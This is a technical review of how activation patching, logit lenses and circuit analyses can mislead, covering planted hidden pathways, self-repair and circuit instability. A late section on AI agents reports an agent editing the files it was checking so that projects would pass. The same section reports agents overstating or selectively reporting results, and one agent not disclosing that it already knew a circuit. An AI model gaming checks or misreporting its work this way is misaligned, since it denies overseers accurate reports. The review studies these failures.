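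A three-number network from their paper shows the effect. It copies its input into the first and third numbers, leaves the second at zero, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. Only the third number normally affects the output, because the second stays at zero. Patching from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally changes the state to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output expected from a successful patch, even though the third number hasn't changed.

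Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are probably common inside feed-forward blocks, because many of the blocks' internal directions do not affect their outputs. They report one in GPT-2 small, for sentences in which John gives something to Mary. It seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block containing it contributed almost nothing to the model's performance on these sentences. They also link the effect to a method for editing facts in a model's weights. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which could explain why editing sometimes succeeds in layers that do not store the fact.

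To detect these cases, they repeat the patch using only the part of $v$ that affects the block's output. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch depended on the part that does not affect the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test rejects good directions too. In the three-number network, both sides agree that the third number is the right place to patch. Patching it gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But the part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part alone raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase. Natural states also vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so a genuine representation can include a part with no effect. Wu and colleagues therefore reject the word "illusion" and regard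 these cases as facts about how networks store information.

The example shows that the test can fail, but it is too small to show how well the test works in a real model. The misleading direction preserves 40% of the effect by the same calculation, so the test ranks it above the correct direction. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that the original code rescales the partial direction to length 1, which they say would make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss instead, since both directions then recover the full output of 5. Because the network outputs only one number, the rescaled patch always replaces everything the output depends on. A feed-forward block outputs hundreds of numbers, so the rescaled test could still distinguish directions there.

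The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues note that the patches in feed-forward blocks produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In their own work with DAS, patches often produce the predicted answer in around 85% of cases, so they conclude that the search found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patches reduced the margin, which can fall a long way without the answer changing. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the patches had no effect, but it makes them a weak example of the danger, since few researchers would trust an explanation that predicts 4% of answers.

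Makelov and colleagues recommend checking a direction's role in the mechanism as well as its effect on the output. They found a direction in the residual stream that passed such checks on the same task, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less likely to mislead. The checks relied on an existing, hand-built account of how GPT-2 performs the task, and no such account is available for most decisions.

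### Planting a wrong route and trying to detect it

The dispute is hard to resolve because nobody knows which patches on a real model succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases in which they did know. They added 24 units at a time to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit computes

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\ u \cdot x - b\big),$$

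where $x$ is the input to a feed-forward block in a later layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The units therefore stay at zero on all of those prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can push $x$ past the threshold. If a patch succeeds and the answer flips when the researchers switch the planted units off, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

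The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. These included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several versions of DAS.

They compared detection methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, the method tends to give genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

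Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones does not reliably detect wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and a local-PCA distance, which measures how far the patched state lies from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted units let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often needed a larger change. Reversing the scores would not make the detector reliable, because the distances performed close to chance on the agreement task in the Pythia models.

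This weakens a safeguard in existing software. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its "divergence-aware patching" uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural states vary in each direction:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of the natural states. The library flags any patched state with a distance above 2. It then labels the patch "pernicious" if the effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses' scores, and "harmless" otherwise.

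Nadaf reports no test of this feature, and Liu and Chen found that Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. The threshold is another problem. For a Gaussian cloud with $d$ dimensions, the average squared distance is $d$, so an ordinary state with 4,096 numbers would have a distance of about 64. If the formula is applied as printed, nearly every state would exceed the threshold, and the "pernicious" label would mark patches with large effects, including the genuine ones the researcher is trying to find.

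Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the patch. For each unit in the later feed-forward blocks, they record its normal range in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while keeping each unit within that range, and measure how much of the margin disappears:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\mathrm{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |m|}.$$

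HPC stands for "hidden-pathway contribution". The score is 1 if a patch produces a margin of 4, the restricted run has a margin of 1, and a typical natural margin is 3. A harmless change that has no effect on later units scores zero.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. Liu and Chen treat that as a basic check, because these pathways have the feature the test is designed to detect. A harder version of the pathway spreads the planted signal over 128 existing units and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual. For these pathways, they also tried a second version of the detector, which moves the later activity towards similar natural runs before restricting each unit. The table gives AUROCs for the in-range pathways.

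| Model and task | Local-PCA distance | Restrict each unit | Move towards natural runs, then restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
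| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version helps most in the larger models, but it does no better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task. Someone using it on a new model would not know which of these results to expect.

Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway. On the gender task, these pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, where the models have a stronger natural signal, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high DAS success rate is therefore poor evidence of how a model normally produces its answer.

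A training penalty on unusual activity in later layers greatly reduced the problem in GPT-2. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked only when DAS could use the genuine signal. When the researchers excluded the directions that carried most of that signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes relied on the planted pathways.

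Liu and Chen also applied their detector to unmodified models. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. In any model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions were suspicious. None of the whole-state patches were, which is reassuring for the many studies that replace the full residual stream at one position.

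Liu and Chen then used the restricted form of DAS to search for hidden pathways. This form cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS finds or the directions along which the states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only one of those main directions left 2,232 successes across three tasks, none suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal is spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure gave 49 suspicious successes out of 154 on the agreement task and 10 out of 71 on the gender task, all at the last position in the prompt. Liu and Chen call these candidates because no one knows the true mechanism.

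Despite the reassuring results, unmodified models could contain many hidden pathways that keep individual units within their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also covers only feed-forward units at the last position, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

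### When later layers compensate

Patches can also miss components that matter. Suppose a researcher removes an attention head that adds 3 to the margin, and in response a later head that usually adds 1 adds 3.5. The margin falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks unimportant even though it normally supplies much of the answer. This compensation is called self-repair.

Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that patching whole components in large language models can miss important ones because of self-repair. Self-repair is harder to spot than ordinary redundancy, in which two components always supply the answer. A backup component may do almost nothing in a normal run, so examining only the active components would miss it.

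One remedy is path patching, which holds later components at their original outputs. In the example, the margin would then fall by the full 3. But fixing the later outputs creates a combination of states that the model would not reach by itself, which brings back the earlier problem. The researcher can also calculate how much the component adds directly to the answer's logit and compare that with the effect of removing it. If the direct contribution is large but removal has little effect, this suggests that something else compensated. Liu and Chen's detector is also vulnerable, because restricting some units may cause others to compensate.

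Self-repair can also be too easy an explanation for a puzzling result. Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching effects for 64 components in each of two reward models, using one pair of responses for each of three qualities. In the Skywork model, the average rank correlation was −0.256, so components with larger direct contributions tended to have slightly smaller patching effects. For helpfulness, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.60 units to the difference in reward but had almost no effect when patched. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensated for it.

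Self-repair cannot explain the null result for the last block, because no later layer exists to respond. That result may instead come from how the software handles responses of different lengths. It copies states only up to the length of the shorter response, but the reward model reads its score from the final token. If the preferred response was longer, the patch never reached that token, and changing the last block at earlier positions could not affect the score. Repeating the test with responses of equal length would show whether this was the cause. Before attributing a null result to self-repair, researchers should therefore check that the patch reached the part of the model that produces the output.

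### Effects that change with the sample

For one pair of prompts, a patching effect is an exact number that anyone can calculate again. Researchers usually want to say more than that, for example that a certain connection helps the model choose the right name in general. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a problem of estimation. If $e$ is a connection between two components, its effect on a clean prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$ is

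$$S(e, x, x') = m\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - m\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e$ is the value that passes along the connection and $m$ is the resulting margin. Because the prompts are a sample from many that the researcher could have used, $S$ is a random variable with an average and a spread.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated these effects exactly for every connection. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

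An average can be reliable despite these spreads. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of about 5% of the average. The spreads cause a larger problem when researchers use the averages to select a circuit, the small set of connections they consider responsible for a behaviour. Two connections with nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and a slightly different sample of prompts can reverse their order.

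To measure how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole selection each time. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. For every pair of circuits, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

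$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Overlap was higher when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or reworded the prompts (0.799). They take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable than the exact list of connections. The figure for rewording leaves out one of the tasks, so it is not directly comparable. It is also unclear why new datasets gave more stable circuits than resamples of an existing one, since a new dataset also has sampling variation.

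Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, different choices of estimator, averaging rule and replacement value reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086 on one task and 0.071 on another. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the circuits they found also depended on how much noise they added.

They recommend repeating the selection on at least 100 resamples, reporting the average overlap, and varying the method's settings and the strength of the intervention. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum average overlap for calling a circuit stable, which none of the three averages above reaches. Because the overlap figure gives minor and vital connections the same weight, it could not reveal that a circuit has a stable core and a changing set of minor connections. Most of the evidence also comes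 from approximate effects in small models.

The same data and code can give different results. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, and wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853 because the trained interventions came out differently. This was a single configuration, and the study's main figures average over many, but the change is a reason not to draw conclusions from one trained intervention.

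### More than one explanation can pass

Better sampling cannot help if several explanations fit the model equally well. For example, the overlap of 0.086 in the instruction-tuned Llama model is between two circuits for predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. One circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, and they shared only three. Used alone, the first disagreed with the full model's answer on 20% of prompts and the second on 19%, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either explanation. The other low overlap, 0.071, is less informative because the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

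Méloux and colleagues measure instability, which they distinguish from non-identifiability, where more than one explanation would remain possible even with unlimited data. They cite their earlier work from 2025, which argues that incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. The new results are consistent with that argument, but some of the variation could come from limited samples or approximate effects.

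The problem is most severe when researchers can choose how to map internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm, a result cited by both Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen. Suppose someone claims that a model adds two numbers by first working out whether to carry a digit. If the two numbers can be identified from each internal state, a flexible mapping could compute the carry from them. To simulate a change in the carry, it could look up the state for another pair of numbers that leads to the required answer. The claim would pass every test even if the model never used a carry.

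Researchers can reduce this freedom by allowing only linear mappings and testing them on inputs that differ from the training data. They can also try to fit the same mapping to an untrained network. If it works there too, its success on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model has learned. But linear mappings will miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. Restricting the mappings also does not rule out the dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues, which appear even when the mapping is a single direction.

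Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should at least state what their conclusions depend on. They borrow the idea of identification assumptions from economics. These are the conditions under which a measurement supports a particular causal claim. For activation patching, they name three:

- The components under study account for all the routes that matter.
- The patch does not activate a dormant route.
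- The measured output, such as the margin, captures the behaviour in question.

Under the proposal, a paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports the claim. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, it would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against the assumption, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumption fails.

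Lin and Liu checked 10 well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section of this kind, although six discussed some of their assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common the problem is. They also report a count of zero for a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the assessors read only the abstracts and basic details, and an abstract cannot show whether the main text contains such a section.

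The proposal would still make claims easier to judge. For example, the finding that layer 24 determines the answer letter in Olmo came from swapping whole natural states, so it is less exposed to the dormant-direction problem than a patch along a trained direction. But the decisive layer changed when the options had numbers instead of letters, so the claim should be limited to lettered options. However, listing an assumption does not make it true, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections that list assumptions could become a formality.

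## Combining the three scales in one analysis

Dataset trends, lens readings and patches each have weaknesses that the other two can expose. A combined analysis uses trends to decide where to look, readings to form a hypothesis and patches to test it.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "The currency used in Kyoto is" and similar sentences about other cities. The analysis has seven steps.

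1. List the currencies that count as answers, and the accepted wordings of each, before looking at any internal state.
2. Check the tools. At the final layer, the lens should reproduce the model's own output. Replacing a state with itself should leave that output unchanged.
3. Divide the cities into two halves, keeping all the prompts about one city together. On the first half, compute the margin at every layer, and plot each prompt's onset as well as the average.
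4. From the same half, choose a few layers and positions. Also choose some typical cases, some where the leading answer changes late and some that the model gets wrong.
5. Read the chosen cases token by token. If "Japan" appears at the position of "Kyoto", predict what should happen when a state from a prompt about Paris replaces that one.
6. Patch the chosen sites on the second half. Repeat each patch with a random change of the same size, and with an unrelated donor, meaning a prompt that does not differ in the information under test.
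7. Report the average effect with an interval. To get one, draw cities at random with replacement, recompute the average many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that an instruction forbids, follows part of this sequence. It plots logit-lens probabilities by layer, with separate curves for failures and successes. It then patches 250 prompts, half of them failures when there were enough, and checks that a run with no patch gives exactly the original probability.

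The unrelated donor shows whether a patch changes the answer because of the information it carries or because any foreign state would. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies this control to a small transformer whose task depends on three variables. Patching the route that should carry one variable transferred the donor's answer only when the donor differed in that variable.

Researchers should also vary the donors. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) patched 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B using four random pairings of prompts and donors. The pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the unstable components were individual attention heads with small effects.

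### Why choosing and testing need separate data

A researcher who searches hundreds of sites for the largest effect will probably pick a site whose measured effect is inflated by chance. Measuring that site again on new prompts removes the inflation, which remains if the same prompts are reused.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this error in models of brain recordings. Choosing the best layer on the test data raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because it was chosen this way. The error can also be small. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) chose the best layer on half of their prompt pairs and scored it on the other half, which changed success rates by at most five percentage points.

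The same caution applies to choices made without looking at the answers. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) warn that choosing how to summarise internal states and then scoring the result on those same states can exaggerate the difference between two kinds of patching. They recommend using separate prompts and donors for the two steps.

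Splitting and resampling by city prevents a related error, which is counting three wordings about Kyoto as three independent tests. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies the same rule to model runs. Its statistics treat the 32 combinations of task and model as independent, rather than all 96 runs, because the three runs in each combination share a model and data. The paper also used its test data only once, after the circuits were chosen.

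### What the search costs

A lens can read every layer and position of a prompt after a single run, but each patch needs its own. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 40 tokens has

$$32 \times 40 = 1{,}280$$

sites, and therefore needs 1,280 reruns for each pair of prompts. In the MicroLens viewer, running a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop takes 1 to 4 seconds per prompt, and each edit takes 4 to 6. At that speed, 1,280 edits would take about 85 to 128 minutes, and 100 pairs would take six to nine days.

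If the first half of the data narrows the search to six sites, running a patch and two controls at each site takes 18 reruns per pair, or 1,800 for 100 pairs. A search guided by a lens may miss sites the lens cannot read. Patching every site for one or two pairs from the first half, or using gradients to estimate the effect of every patch, would catch some of them.

Patching sites one at a time also cannot show whether their effects add up. Suppose the margin is 3 in the original run. It falls to 1 when a researcher changes component A and holds B at its original output, and to 2 when only B changes. If the effects add, changing both should give 0. Kadu and colleagues measure the departure from that prediction:

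$$T = m(A',B') - m(A',B) - m(A,B') + m(A,B),$$

where a prime marks a changed component. If the margin with both changes is actually −2, then $T = -2 - 1 - 2 + 3 = -2$. An ordinary patch of A cannot supply the second term, because B recomputes its output in response.

They ran the missing combinations on two groups of GPT-2 small heads, one that suppresses a repeated name and one that copies the remaining name to the output. In a typical run, $T$ was 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect, though the largest departure was 17.4%. Adding the effects therefore gave a nearly correct result for these heads, but any explanation that combines separately patched components needs the same check.

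### When readings and patches disagree

The lens and the patch can agree or disagree in several ways, and each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, and the patch works | The state carries information that affects the answer on these prompts | The patch wrote the output in directly, opened a dormant route, or worked through other information in the state |
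| Readable, but the patch fails | The answer does not depend on this copy of the information | Later layers overwrote the patched state, a backup route restored the answer, or later tokens had already read the original state |
| Unreadable, but the patch works | The state matters, but the lens does not show why | The lens is wrong for this layer or word, the state carries something other than the word sought, or the patch wrote the output in directly |
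| Dataset trend present, but absent in this case | The trend does not describe this case | The average mixes different groups, the lens misses this particular word, or the model used another route |

Mazaheri's main experiment was designed to detect whether a patch wrote in the output directly. Each prompt contained a passage and its own table matching languages to symbols, and the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. After a patch, the predicted answer was the recipient table's symbol for the donor's language. That symbol appeared nowhere in the donor's prompt, so copying the donor's output could not produce it.

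The experiment also showed that how strongly a word appears in a reading is a poor measure of how much it affects the answer. At layer 39 of 64, replacing the attention output made the donor's language almost as readable as replacing the whole residual stream did. But the attention patch produced the predicted symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 for the whole stream, though it did raise that symbol's margin slightly.

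Running the lens again after a patch can help explain why the patch failed. When Mazaheri inserted a donor's state at layer 33, the donor's language had disappeared from the readings by a later group of layers. About half of the effect survived from a patch at layer 36, and nearly all from one at layer 39. The early patches failed because their content did not last. Later layers may have recomputed the original language from the passage.

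### An invented example

In this invented example, a 12-layer model completes sentences about the currencies of 20 cities, with three wordings for each city. A researcher uses ten of the cities to choose which sites to test. In the prompts about those ten cities, the country usually becomes readable at the city's position by layer 5. The researcher chooses three layers at that position and tests them on the 30 prompts about the other ten cities.

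| Layer, at the city's position | Country readable | Patch gives the donor's currency | Random change gives it | Answer changes with a donor from the same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 5 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

At layer 5, the country is readable and the patch works. Seven layers still follow, so the patch is unlikely to have written the currency in directly. At layer 10, the country is still readable but the patch fails, probably because the needed information has already reached the last position. A patch at the last position would test this.

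At layer 2, the patch works although the country is rarely readable. The lens may be unsuited to such an early layer, or the state may contain only the city's name, from which later layers retrieve the country. The same-country donor cannot distinguish these explanations, because the answer would stay the same under both.

The three prompts without a readable country at layer 5 are all about Toledo. The researcher meant the Spanish city, but the lens shows "Ohio" and the model answers "dollar". The patch still works on these prompts, so the model seems to follow its usual steps with a different country. Without checking the lens readings for individual prompts, the researcher might have treated Toledo as a failure of the method.

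The 24 successes come from eight cities that worked in every wording, and the six failures come from the other two cities. Resampling prompts gives an interval of about 63% to 93% for the success rate. Resampling cities gives 50% to 100%, which better reflects the small sample of ten cities.

### Reading, tracing and editing with MicroLens

The MicroLens viewer displays a model's states as a grid of tokens and layers. A user can read any state with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, trace where its information came from, change it and rerun the layers above it. Zahedi and colleagues tested the viewer on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers.

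To trace a state, the viewer multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that attention brings in, since a token can receive a high weight and contribute little. On a prompt that ends "Q: Russia A:", the trace runs from the answer down through the last position and into the position of "Russia" in the middle layers. The trace is only a guide because it ignores the feed-forward blocks. Copying a state from the same prompt about Japan into the position of "Russia" tests it. The copy changes the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" when made at layers up to 21, but has no effect from layer 22 on.

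A more selective edit swaps one word for another. If $d_o$ and $d_n$ are the lens's directions for the old and new words, each with length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|h \cdot d_o|\,d_n,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. For example, if the state is (3, 2), the old direction is (1, 0), the new one is (0, 1) and $s$ is 2, the edit removes 3 from the first number and adds 6 to the second, giving (0, 8).

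The main case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" in the top five at the "Dallas" position from layer 6. "Texas" reaches the last position at layer 23, and "Austin" follows at layer 26. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the "Dallas" position in layer 21 changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US questions, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while random edits never did.

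At the last position, "Texas" is also readable, but the swap gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state information at the city's position. The swap alone is weak support for this, because an edit that makes the model name a state may be inserting that output directly. Copying whole hidden states gives better evidence. At the last position, hidden states copied from a question about Oakland had no effect up to layer 24, although "Texas" was usually readable there by layer 23. They changed the answer from layer 25, just as copying at the city's position stopped working.

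An edit also casts doubt on one of the study's dataset trends. For US questions, the state became readable before the capital 92% of the time. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of questions, as it would if the model had memorised the link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country changed the capital in 98% of those pairs, so the model seems to use the country. It is still unclear whether the lens's direction for a country also carries some information about its capital.

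Antonyms and translations showed the opposite mismatch. Copying the word's whole state changed the answer in 80% to 88% of cases, but swapping along the Jacobian lens's directions worked in at most 1%. The lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions in layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, perhaps because the lens averages over many contexts.

Zahedi and colleagues also asked the model 400 questions and told it to reason step by step. For the 258 it answered correctly, they checked whether either lens ranked the final answer first at any layer or position before the reasoning began.

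| Type of question | Correct, out of 100 | Readable early, logit lens | Readable early, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Two linked facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction or tracking over several steps | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

Checking so many states gives a word many chances to rank first, but a plausible wrong answer did so for at most 5% of questions in the first three groups. The readings therefore reflect the model's answers. In the ordering puzzles, wrong answers ranked first more often than right ones, at 16% to 20%, so the model probably finds those solutions while it writes.

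The study made no edits in this part, so the early answers may have had no influence on the final ones. It also left out the 142 wrong answers, so it does not show whether an early reading could be used to predict a mistake. Zahedi and colleagues suggest swapping the early answer and checking whether the reasoning changes or only the conclusion does.

### PatchLens and its users

*PatchLens* lets people who do not program use the logit lens and activation patching. A user writes two prompts, sees a grid of top-ranked tokens for each and drags a state from one grid to the other. In one demonstration on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Dragging that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", even though "France" ranked higher in the reading.

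In an early workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Most found something interesting in their own prompts but could not tell whether it was typical. One student looked for gender stereotypes with a list that paired "actor" with "actress" and ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the final prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student did not know how to generalize from this. Others asked for a way to change the model's internal states and see the effect.

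Thirty-two people without formal AI training used the finished tool, PatchLens, while 29 others used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. On a later test of how such models produce text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 out of 13 and the other group 8.66, but the interval for the difference included zero. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of them wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one in the other group.

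PatchLens users rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one topic in the other group. Their weakest topics included the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. More than a third had trouble interpreting the display, and one spent a long time on patching without being sure it had worked. The test had no questions about lens readings or patches, so the study cannot show whether users drew the right conclusions from them. The interface patches only one site in one pair of prompts at a time, so users face the same problem as the workshop students.

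### When AI agents run the analysis

AI agents could run far more of these experiments than people can, but their conclusions need checking too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and asked it to explain the role of each component in six previously studied circuits. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, and GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

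The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but some of that agreement could come from memory. Without running any experiment, Claude could list the heads in one of the six circuits and describe their roles. It could also guess plausible roles in other circuits. During the analysis, it did not mention recognising the circuit it knew and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader would not have noticed that it had prior knowledge.

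Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory or evidence by mixing random noise into the experimental results for that circuit. Accuracy dropped clearly once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent used the results. At lower noise levels, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent relied on memory or because it could detect the pattern despite the noise.

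Disagreement with the published work is hard to interpret as well. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Comparing final explanations also doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. The agent tested its ideas on new prompts, yet it scored about the same as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. Scores varied considerably between runs.

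As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads, since two heads with the same role should be interchangeable. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads could replace members of their own group better than members of other groups. Human groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, random ones −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. The test itself may partly explain the low human scores, because a head moved to another layer receives its input in a different form.

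Other faults appear only when someone reruns the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them by AI agents. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's original margin, meaning the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer. A third still argued for its proposed circuit even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components as a control.

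Bai and colleagues used another AI agent to find many of these faults. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified and found 51 more. But in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that a project would pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

Newer agents still find features that respond to a concept more easily than features that change a model's output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding internal features for concepts such as Portuguese text. For picking features that respond selectively to the concept, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100, compared with 98.92 for features chosen by experts. For picking features that push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. The agents could measure which texts activated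 a feature, but they had no tool for testing its effect on the output before submitting it. Some of the gap may therefore come from choosing features by their activations alone.

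## Studies that read and intervene on the same decisions

Four studies from 2026 read a model's internal states and then changed them on the same kind of question. Three of them examined wrong answers to find out whether the right answer was present in the states and then lost. Their conclusions depend heavily on where they made the change, because an edit close to the output can produce an answer that the model's own computation did not support.

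### Answer centroids

Rana built his 2,256 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that the same answers would recur. The questions have only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "Argentina", for example, can be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin.

Rana's average state for each answer is its answer centroid. At each layer, he averaged the last-position states $h_q$ over the set $Q_a$ of questions that the model answered with $a$:

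$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q .$$

If the model wrongly answers a question with "Chile", that question counts towards the centroid for Chile. Questions about half of the subjects, such as people and towns, supplied the centroids, and questions about the other half tested them. Readability is the share of test questions that are closer to the centroid for the model's own answer than to the centroid for any other answer of the same kind.

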